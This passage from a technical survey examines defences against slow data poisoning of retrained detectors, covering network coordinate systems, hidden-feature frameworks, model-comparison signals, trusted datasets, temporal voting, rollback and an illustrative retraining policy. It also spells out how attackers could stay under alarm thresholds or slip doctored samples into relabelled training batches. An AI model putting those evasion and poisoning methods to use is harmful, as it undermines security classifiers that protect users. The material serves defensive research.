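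Becker and colleagues attribute the poor results to too little clean training data, since those runs had only 10 and 15 clean intervals. When half the intervals were clean, the trees' false positive rates on PlanetLab were between 5% and 14%.

The trees detect a pattern in the errors but can't identify its cause. If congestion or a rerouted cable raises the errors of most nodes, a tree can only classify this as "attack" or "no attack", and the study doesn't test such events separately. Becker and colleagues argue that their trees don't need repeated retraining, but without it the trees keep a fixed reference and will raise false alarms if internet delays change permanently. Retraining requires someone to label the recent intervals correctly, and that person would label an unnoticed frog-boiling attack "no attack".

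An attacker who knows the method can try to keep the median low, for example by misplacing only a minority of the nodes. Attackers can also report low errors for themselves, as they did in the experiments, which pulls the median down a little. In these tests, the trees detected attacks that split the network, but those attackers weren't trying to avoid this detector.

### Features the attacker can't probe

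Sethi and Kantardzic propose leaving some useful features out of the deployed classifier, so that attackers trying to evade it can't learn about those features by probing it. In their example, a legitimate input has the features (1, 1) and a malicious one has (0, 0). If the classifier uses both features, an attacker can learn to send (1, 1), which nobody can distinguish from a legitimate input. If it uses only the first, it accepts (1, 0) as readily as (1, 1), so probing cannot reveal that the second feature matters.

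Their framework, Predict-Detect, ranks the features by how well they separate the classes and deals them out in turn to two models. The prediction model classifies the inputs, and the hidden detection model only checks for disagreement. After each input, the framework updates a running disagreement rate,

PD<sub>t</sub> = λ · PD<sub>t−1</sub> + (1 − λ) · d<sub>t</sub>,

where d<sub>t</sub> is 1 if the models disagree and 0 otherwise, and λ is 0.998 for a chunk of 500 inputs. If the rate moves more than three standard deviations from its value on the training data, the framework asks an expert to label the next 500 inputs. It retrains both models on these inputs, but only if the labels show that accuracy has dropped significantly.

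Sethi and Kantardzic simulated streams of 20,000 inputs from four datasets. The attacker mixed probes into the malicious inputs, then switched to evasive inputs halfway through each stream. The table gives accuracy over the whole stream. After an alarm, the framework could keep the existing division of the features or make a new one.

| Data | No retraining | All inputs labelled | Hidden features, same division | Hidden features, new division |
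|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data | 74.2% | 95.7% | 85.4% | 93.7% |
| Mouse movements of people and bots | 74.3% | 97.7% | 97.4% | 96.5% |
| Phishing pages | 68.9% | 93.8% | 90.1% | 91.3% |
| Handwritten 0s and 8s | 71.9% | 95.6% | 91.8% | 92.9% |

The framework detected the attack in all four streams and needed labels for only 2.5% to 5% of the inputs. An earlier detector by the same team, which counts inputs close to the decision boundary, missed all four attacks. The simulated attacker had discarded any input that seemed likely to fall near that boundary.

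In longer streams with five attacks each, the framework raised exactly five alarms on every dataset when it made new divisions, and five to seven, including a few false alarms, when it kept the same division. Hiding only 10% of the features also caused false alarms on two datasets, and Sethi and Kantardzic recommend hiding 25% to 50%.

Disagreement between the models also helps operators choose which inputs to label. In one artificial stream, 5% of the inputs were attacks, and an expert could label only 5% of the inputs collected after an alarm. Choosing these at random gave a retraining set that was 4% malicious. Taking up to half of the set from inputs on which the models disagreed raised that share to 48%. The F-measure, which combines precision and the share of attacks found, rose from 0.66 to 0.84.

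All these were evasion attacks, although their inputs ended up in the retraining data. Each attack started abruptly, and the legitimate inputs never drifted. The framework's fixed reference should help against a slower attack, but an attacker can still stay below the threshold. If the models normally disagree on 5% of inputs and the alarm threshold is 8%, evasive inputs that the hidden model recognises can make up about 3% of the traffic without triggering the alarm.

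Natural drift can also make the models disagree. If legitimate web pages adopt a new design that changes only the hidden features, the disagreement rate rises. The expert's labels would then show that the prediction model is still accurate, so the framework wouldn't retrain. If the new design did lower the model's accuracy, the framework would retrain just as it does after an attack. The framework therefore checks whether a change does harm without determining whether an attacker caused it, which is sufficient for handling evasion.

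This does not hold for poisoning. An attacker who knows the method could trigger an alarm with a burst of evasive malware, then fill the next 500 inputs with doctored harmless programs. The expert would correctly label them benign, and even 50 of them would make up 10% of the new training set.

Hiding features also protects only against probing. Someone who has a few legitimate inputs can copy all their features without knowing which ones matter. Sethi and Kantardzic point out that each new division of the features moves some hidden ones into the deployed model, so an attacker could learn about all of them over several rounds. The two researchers know of no documented case of this but advise keeping the same division for as long as it works.

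### Comparing the model with its earlier self

Operators can also compare the deployed model with an older copy that has the same features. *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) uses this comparison against the attack by Pang and colleagues, in which small changes to training images prepare a model for one damaging batch. The attacker calculates these changes from the current model's parameters, so they should affect the current model's output differently from an older model's.

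The signal, Memorization Discrepancy, is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the class probabilities that the old and current models give for the same image. If the old model gives 70% for "cat" and 30% for "dog", and the current one gives 75% and 25%, the discrepancy is 0.006. If the current model gives 95% and 5%, it is 0.32.

If an incoming image's discrepancy is above a threshold, the defence changes the image slightly in the direction that lowers the current model's loss, which should undo some of the attacker's changes. It repeats this until the discrepancy falls below the threshold or it reaches a step limit, then trains on the result. The threshold rises with each batch because the discrepancy of clean images also grows as the model moves away from its old copy.

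Zhu and colleagues trained a network on clean images for 40 passes before attacking it. The simulated attacker sent the final batch as soon as the training loss passed a set limit. The table gives the results on CIFAR-10, where accuracy before the attack was 86.3%. The second column comes from separate runs with 100 further batches of clean data.

| Defence | Accuracy after clean batches | Preparatory batches | Accuracy after preparation | Accuracy after final batch |
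|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4% | 1 | 75.7% | 50.4% |
| Gradient clipping | 86.2% | 3 | 79.7% | 75.1% |
| Correcting every image | 77.2% | 3 | 80.1% | 75.3% |
| Correcting images above the threshold | 84.7% | 3 | 81.2% | 77.3% |

The new defence preserves far more accuracy on clean data than correcting every image does. Its advantage over gradient clipping, which only limits the size of each training step, is small. Its final accuracy was 2.2 points higher than clipping's under attack but 1.5 points lower on clean data, and it needed about 0.32 seconds of training time per batch, compared with 0.03 for clipping. On CIFAR-100, a dataset with a hundred classes, its final accuracy was 1.6 points higher under attack but 5.2 points lower on clean data.

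Across all datasets, the preparation for these attacks lasted one to nine batches of 100 images, so the study doesn't test an attack that takes months.

The signal also depends on the choice of old model. With VGG-11, another network design, clean images had a higher average discrepancy than poisoned ones at five of the six shortest intervals tested, up to 24 passes. The average for poisoned images was clearly higher only with older copies. The results also depend on the threshold. At a high setting, accuracy was 87.1%, but 87.5% of the poisoned samples got past the defence. At a low setting, 12.5% got past and accuracy was 80.8%. At the middle setting, 37.5% got past. All three shares of missed samples are multiples of one eighth, so they may rest on very few samples.

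Of the four methods, this one comes closest to identifying a cause, because it looks for changes that someone calculated from the current model. But natural drift can produce the same signal. If traffic on a link has grown from 100 units to 140 and the model has adapted correctly, the old model classifies a reading of 140 as abnormal and the current one classifies it as normal. The two models' outputs then differ most on the data that the operators want the model to learn.

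Zhu and colleagues represented natural change by giving the CIFAR-10 model photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of its ten classes. They acknowledge that such images can also have a high discrepancy, but they found that the discrepancy of poisoned images depended more strongly on the age of the old model. They add that images as different as house numbers are easy to remove by other means. In a retrained detector, removing unfamiliar but legitimate data would defeat the purpose of retraining. The model in the test was also never trained on the house numbers, whereas during real drift it would learn from the new data. Even without drift, the average discrepancy of clean CIFAR-10 batches rose from 0.29 to 0.78 over eleven batches, while the threshold in the main experiment would have risen only from 0.52 to 0.72.

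Zhu and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the method and keeps the discrepancy low. As this restriction tightened, the accuracy drop that the final batch caused in an undefended model shrank from 30 points without the restriction to 21, 11 and then 5 points. Avoiding the detector therefore weakens an attack meant to cause a sudden collapse. It may not weaken a frog-boiling attack, because chaff sent at random times doesn't depend on the current model's parameters.

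## Retraining rules and reference points that are harder to shift

No detector described so far reliably identifies the cause of a drift, so operators also need rules that limit the harm whatever the cause. These rules can restrict how much the model changes, how soon it trains on new data, or how much of the data one source supplies. They apply to genuine and poisoned data alike, so they also slow the model's response to natural drift.

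### Trusted data outside the loop

Bursztein recommends a "golden dataset" of curated attacks and normal content, which a new classifier must handle correctly before it goes into production. A frog-boiling attack can't change this set if recently accepted data is never added to it. On the backbone, the set could consist of simulated floods added to a week of traffic that engineers have checked. The monitor that Rubinstein and colleagues poisoned for a week missed 28% of floods, so a rule against deploying any model that misses more than 10% would probably have blocked it.

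The golden set has to be the only reference in the test. Trusted nodes failed to protect Vivaldi when they supplied only part of the information and attackers could influence the rest. The set also reveals errors only on the kinds of input it contains. A backdoored model, which misclassifies only inputs with features the attacker added, would pass a test on ordinary malware.

As the set ages, it starts to block updates that correctly follow natural drift. If engineers reroute a line, a correct new model may fail on the stored traffic, and the operators then have to overrule the test or keep an outdated model. An old set can also let a bad model pass, since it contains no traffic from newer customers.

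Operators who refresh the reference set with recently accepted data give an attacker a chance to add poisoned examples to it. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) measured the damage a few such examples can do by testing five image-classifier defences that each rely on a small set of supposedly clean images.

| Defence and purpose | False examples in the trusted set | Measure | Clean set | Contaminated set |
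|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency Detector, finds poisoned images | 1 of 100 | poisoned images found | 99.95% | 3.11% |
| MNTD, finds poisoned models | 10 of 1,000 | detection score (guessing gives 50%) | 99.92% | 62.78% |
| I-BAU, removes backdoors | 8 of 1,000 | attacks that still succeed | 12.58% | 81.82% |
| Neural Cleanse, removes backdoors | 30 of 1,000 | attacks that still succeed | 18.83% | 62.67% |
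| MW-Net, trains despite false labels | 20 of 100 | accuracy | 91.18% | 81.84% |

Zeng and colleagues say that performance drops sharply when less than 1% of examples are false, and *SAGE* (2026) repeats this claim for all five defences. The table supports it only for I-BAU. When a fifth of its trusted labels were false, MW-Net was still almost 12 points more accurate than training without a defence.

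For the Frequency Detector, however, a single false image was enough. If 1% of recent data is false, a random sample of 100 has a 63% chance of containing at least one false example. Human inspection reduces the risk from some attacks. In the study by Zeng and colleagues, people were good at noticing false labels but did little better than chance when the attacker had changed only the images.

*SAGE* proposes a small verified set that includes samples labelled as poison. Operators can build one after an incident, but they have no verified examples of a frog-boiling attack they haven't yet noticed.

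### A limit on total displacement

Besides running the per-batch test, operators can store the last audited model and not deploy any model more than a distance L from it. Small steps can then move the deployed model at most L from the audited one before a person investigates.

Capping each step doesn't have this effect. *BlockSDN-VC* (2025), a newer coordinate system for blockchain networks, limits each shift of a node to 75 milliseconds once the node's median prediction error is below 30%. Ten permitted shifts can still move the node by 750 milliseconds.

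Suppose the link's audited average is 100 units and L is 10. An attacker who adds 4 units a week exceeds the limit in the third week, but natural growth of 2 units a week also exceeds it in the sixth. In both cases, the operators have to audit the model or let it go stale.

The rule measures how far the model is from the audited model, but the harm depends on how far it is from where clean data would have put it. If the average of honest traffic falls by 6 units while an attacker holds the model 10 units above the audited average, the model is 16 units too high.

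If the audited model is already poisoned, the limit can prevent the poison's removal, because a clean refit may be farther from that model than the limit allows. Each audit that misses an attack also lets the attacker shift the model by up to another L.

### Newton

Chan-Tin and colleagues concluded that neither statistical filters nor reputation could secure a network coordinate system. In *Securing Virtual Coordinates by Enforcing Physical Laws*, Seibert, Becker and colleagues present Newton, which extends Vivaldi with checks based on the laws of motion, a reference that doesn't depend on past behaviour.

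Vivaldi treats each pair of nodes as if a spring connected them. The measured delay is the spring's resting length and the distance on the map is its current length, so the difference between them determines the force on a node. Newton uses three rules that such springs should obey:

- Forces should balance, so the nodes' average position should stay at the origin of the map, where all nodes start. Each node checks the average of its own position and those of its randomly chosen neighbours. If it is more than 20 milliseconds from the origin, the node ignores the neighbour whose past forces contributed most to the shift.
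- Nodes that are close together should respond alike to the same force. A node calculates where a nearby neighbour should have moved, and rejects an update that is more than 35 milliseconds away from that position.
- Forces should shrink as the springs settle. Real delays don't fit a map perfectly, and a fixed rate of decrease proved too strict. Newton therefore rejects any force far above the median, using the same robust measure of spread as ANTIDOTE.

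In a frog-boiling attack, the false positions move in one direction and shift the average. Seibert and colleagues simulated this with 1,740 nodes, 10% of them malicious. With an older outlier filter, the average position moved close to (100, 100), in milliseconds. With Newton, it almost reached (13, 15), about 20 milliseconds from the origin, where honest nodes began to reject the attackers' updates. Newton stayed accurate when up to half of the nodes were malicious, but became less accurate at 60% and 70%. On 500 PlanetLab nodes, frog-boiling was the most effective attack on plain Vivaldi and had no effect on Newton.

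Newton also coped with some natural drift. Over four days on 350 PlanetLab nodes, 12% of the routes changed, and the median prediction error still fell from 6 milliseconds to 3. But the rule for nearby neighbours rejects some honest updates. With a threshold of 35 milliseconds, it caught 84% of malicious updates and rejected 11% of honest ones. With a threshold of 10 milliseconds, it caught 98% but rejected 57% of honest updates.

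Attackers who know the thresholds can stay just below them. When 30% of the nodes did this in simulation, the error didn't rise significantly. Slowly rotating the false positions around the origin, which keeps the average in place, made Newton's coordinates less stable than usual, but no less stable than Vivaldi's are without an attack.

Silva later found a more serious weakness in Newton (*Building More Decentralized Blockchains Using Secure Virtual Coordinates*). Newton withstood all the known attacks in Silva's simulations, but a new attack by 30% of the nodes raised the median error to about 25–50 milliseconds. The new attack had almost no effect if it began after the network had settled.

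Newton's checks are based only partly on physical laws. Seibert and colleagues set the thresholds from measurements on PlanetLab, and the median force depends on a node's current neighbours, which may be attackers. In their simulations, every node joined at the start and stayed. If many nodes from one region left a real network, the average position of the remaining nodes could shift without an attack.

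Few other domains have such laws. Newton can use them because Vivaldi's designers programmed the nodes to act like springs. Industrial plants come closest, since the water flowing into a tank must equal the outflow plus the change in the amount stored. A false level reading contradicts the flow meters unless the attacker falsifies those too. On the backbone, a similar balance between incoming and outgoing traffic can expose false volume reports but not chaff, which is real traffic and so obeys the balance. No law determines how much traffic customers send, which features a harmless program has, or which messages people regard as spam.

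### Slower or later retraining

With a threshold of 5 units per retraining, an attacker can move a model retrained weekly by up to 260 units a year, but one retrained monthly by only 60. With monthly retraining, however, the threshold would also reject legitimate growth of 2 units a week, which adds up to more than 8 units a month. If the operators raise the threshold to 20 to allow for this growth, the attacker can move the monthly model by up to 240 units a year, almost as far as the weekly one.

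Alternatively, operators can keep retraining every week but hold each batch back first, which gives drift detectors and outside reports time to reveal a problem. In the earlier example with a mean rising by 0.01 standard deviations per batch, comparison with a fixed reference was likely to reveal the attack around batch 14. If operators hold data back for 14 batches, they can expect the alarm before any false data reach the model. With weekly batches and honest growth of 2 units a week, this delay leaves the model 28 units behind. Natural drift may set off the alarm instead if the reference has aged, and the wait may reveal nothing if the reference contains poison.

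Adding older training data can affect accuracy very differently across categories in the same dataset. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, trained classifiers to assign news headlines to 41 categories. Training on the latest twelve months instead of the latest month reduced overall accuracy only from 54.1% to 53.2%. But accuracy fell from 59.0% to 25.6% for world news and rose from 52.3% to 62.3% for travel. Operators who check only overall accuracy could miss that a retraining rule has made the model much less accurate on one kind of input.

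### Comparing and combining archived models

Bursztein advises comparing each new classifier with the previous one, for example by running both on the same traffic while only the old one makes decisions. This can reveal a large injection. A frog-boiling attack may change too little between versions to notice, so operators should also compare the new model with one from several months ago. Natural drift also makes those two models disagree, and if the older model is already poisoned, the comparison misses any poisoning that happened before it was archived.

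A detector can also combine archived models by taking their most common answer. Wang and Feizi trained one classifier per month and did this with the latest ones. They used 191,939 HuffPost headlines from 2012 to 2017 and tested on the 91,329 from the later months. With 24 classifiers, each trained on a single month, they could guarantee correct answers for a sizeable share of headlines if the attack had started no more than 8 to 11 months earlier. The guarantee also covered attacks that lasted no more than 6 to 9 months, whenever they started. It holds however many false headlines the attacker adds, provided nobody can falsify their dates.

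The guarantee holds because false data from one month reach only one classifier. If each classifier trained on 12 months of data, a single month of poison would reach 12 classifiers. When all 24 classifiers agree on a label, an attacker has to change at least 12 votes, which takes 12 months. The vote therefore provides no guarantee against a frog-boiling attack that lasts for years, and poisoned classifiers keep voting for up to two years unless the operators remove them.

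The vote also delays legitimate changes. If the correct label for some input changes and the earlier classifiers all give the old one, the vote takes about a year to switch to the new label. Even so, Wang and Feizi found that larger votes reduced overall accuracy only slightly. The vote also adds little work, since the operators still train only one new classifier a month.

### Rollback

When operators discover an attack, they can replace the poisoned model with an archived one. Wang and Feizi suggest in a remark that reversing attacks soon after they succeed could make poisoning much less useful, especially if each new attempt takes a long time. Bursztein advises operators to have controls ready to delay or halt processing while they repair a classifier.

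Rollback works only if the archived model is older than the attack. In the earlier example with one false alarm a year, CUSUM took 12 weeks on average to detect the most damaging constant shift. By then, operators who had kept only the last four weekly models would have none from before the attack. Operators also have to remove the false data, or the next refit will shift the model again.

Rollback also undoes the model's adjustment to natural drift. If honest traffic grows by 2 units a week, a model from 15 weeks ago is 30 units too low. An attacker can exploit this by occasionally sending obviously false data, so that the operators keep returning to an outdated model. Automatic rollback makes this attack easier. Honest drift can also trigger Kloft and Laskov's rule, which returns to an earlier state when false alarms rise.

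### Limits on one source's share

Bursztein recommends preventing a small group of users or internet addresses from supplying a large fraction of the training data. Operators can limit the number of examples per user, or give each further example from the same user less weight. This lowers the poisoning fraction ν. In the earlier centroid example with a radius of 3, the centre stops at 1.53 if the attacker supplies 30% of the data, and at 0.163 if the attacker supplies 5%.

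The limit applies to each account, but one person can have many. If no account may supply more than 0.1% of the data, an attacker needs 50 accounts to reach 5%. Bursztein reports that restrictions on how often one account or address can act are a major reason for the black market in accounts and addresses. A list of trusted accounts also goes out of date when someone hijacks one of them.

A limit also affects honest sources. If a mail service gains a large business customer, the limit may leave too few of that customer's messages in the training data for the filter to learn what they normally look like. On the backbone, each reading is a total for the whole link, so the operators would need separate records for each entry site to apply a limit.

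### Inspecting the most unusual samples

People can usually check only a small part of the new data before a model trains on it. In the August 2026 study by Yang and colleagues, a drift detector ranks all the programs from one month by how much they have drifted. Analysts examine the top 500 and block any malware they find. The most drifted samples also enter the next training set.

The data were Windows programs from Bodmas and Android apps from Androzoo.

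| Data | Initial training set (malware / harmless) | Month to inspect | New programs (malware / harmless) | Share that 500 inspections cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bodmas | 4,741 / 17,565 | November 2019 | 2,494 / 3,718 | 8% |
| Androzoo | 4,542 / 40,947 | February 2020 | 406 / 3,697 | 12% |

The attacker adds the same features to harmless programs and later to malware. The malware gets through only if the classifier labels it harmless and the drift detector ranks it outside the top 500. One test on Androzoo used a budget of 200.

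Against the classifier alone, just 100 doctored programs on Bodmas let 87% to 100% of the malware pass as harmless, depending on the model the attacker used to choose the features. With 1,000, the range was 91% to 100%.

When the malware also had to avoid inspection, more poison sometimes lowered the attack's success with two drift detectors, CADE and Transcendent. CADE uses an autoencoder to compress each program into a few numbers, then measures the program's distance from the centre of each class. Transcendent measures how typical a program is of its predicted class. The effect appeared with Transcendent when it used the same kind of autoencoder as CADE.

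Yang and colleagues attribute the effect to the autoencoder's limited space. The autoencoder has to reconstruct every training sample, so it must keep the doctored programs distinguishable. As their number grows, there isn't enough room near the centre of the harmless class, and the autoencoder places samples with the added features further away. The detector then ranks the attacker's malware as more drifted. In one Bodmas test, the average distance from the harmless centre rose from 1.15 with 100 doctored programs to 2.33 with 1,000. When the attacker chose the features with a different model, the average distance fell slightly, from 1.77 to 1.67, so operators can't rely on this effect.

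The study tests a backdoor that the attacker inserts at a single retraining. It doesn't show what would happen if a few doctored programs entered the training data each month and the autoencoder had time to adapt.

Natural drift can use up the inspection budget too. If hundreds of unusual but harmless apps appear in one month, they may fill most of the 500 places and leave malware uninspected. A detector with outdated training data has the same problem, because most new programs look unusual to it.

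### An illustrative policy for the traffic monitor

The operators of the weekly traffic monitor could combine several of these rules. In this example, which uses illustrative numbers, the link averages 100 units, legitimate traffic grows by 1 unit a week, and the per-batch test accepts any week within 5 units of the previous one. For simplicity, the example follows only the average. A real policy for the PCA monitor would also have to limit changes in the variance, which the chaff attack exploits.

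The operators adopt four rules:

1. Hold each week's data for four weeks before training on them.
2. Deploy no model more than 10 units from the last audited one.
3. If a new model exceeds this limit, keep the current model in service during a two-week audit. Hold an audit at least every 26 weeks in any case.
4. Keep all weekly models and their training data for two years.

Without an attack, the model is normally 4 units behind the traffic. It reaches the limit after ten weeks and stays frozen in weeks 11 and 12, by which time it is 6 units behind. A newly audited model replaces it in week 13. The policy therefore requires four audits a year and leaves the model frozen for eight weeks of it. The table shows how these figures change with the limit. Its last column assumes that legitimate traffic would otherwise have stayed level.

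| Limit in units | Audits a year | Frozen weeks a year | Largest shift by an attacker between audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.5 | 13 | 5 units |
| 10 | 4 | 8 | 10 units |
| 23 | 2 | 4 | 23 units |

Now suppose that, just after an audit, an attacker starts to add another 4 units each week. Without the policy, the attack would shift the model by 40 units in ten weeks. With the policy, honest growth alone moves the model by 4 units in the first four weeks. The first false data reach the model in week 5, when it moves another 5 units, 4 of them due to the attack. The next refit would exceed the limit, so an audit begins in week 6.

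If the audit finds the chaff and the attack stops at the end of week 7, the operators can restore the last clean model and delete the false data. But the first clean data after the attack don't reach the model until week 12. By week 11, the restored model is 11 units behind, unless the operators shorten the waiting period.

The policy works less well against an attacker who adds only 0.2 units each week. Total growth is then 1.2 units a week, so audits happen every 11 weeks instead of 13. If the auditors can predict honest growth only to within 20%, they may approve the model every time. Each audit resets the reference, so the attack can add 10.4 units in a year, more than the limit of 10.

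Records of where the traffic entered would help here. Suppose honest growth is equal at twelve entry sites and the attacker controls one of them. Traffic from that site grows by 0.28 units a week, compared with 0.08 at the others. A rule requiring an audit once any site has added more than 2 units since the last audit would trigger one in the eighth week, after the attacker has added 1.6 units. If a large new customer connected at one site, the same rule would require another audit and two more frozen weeks.
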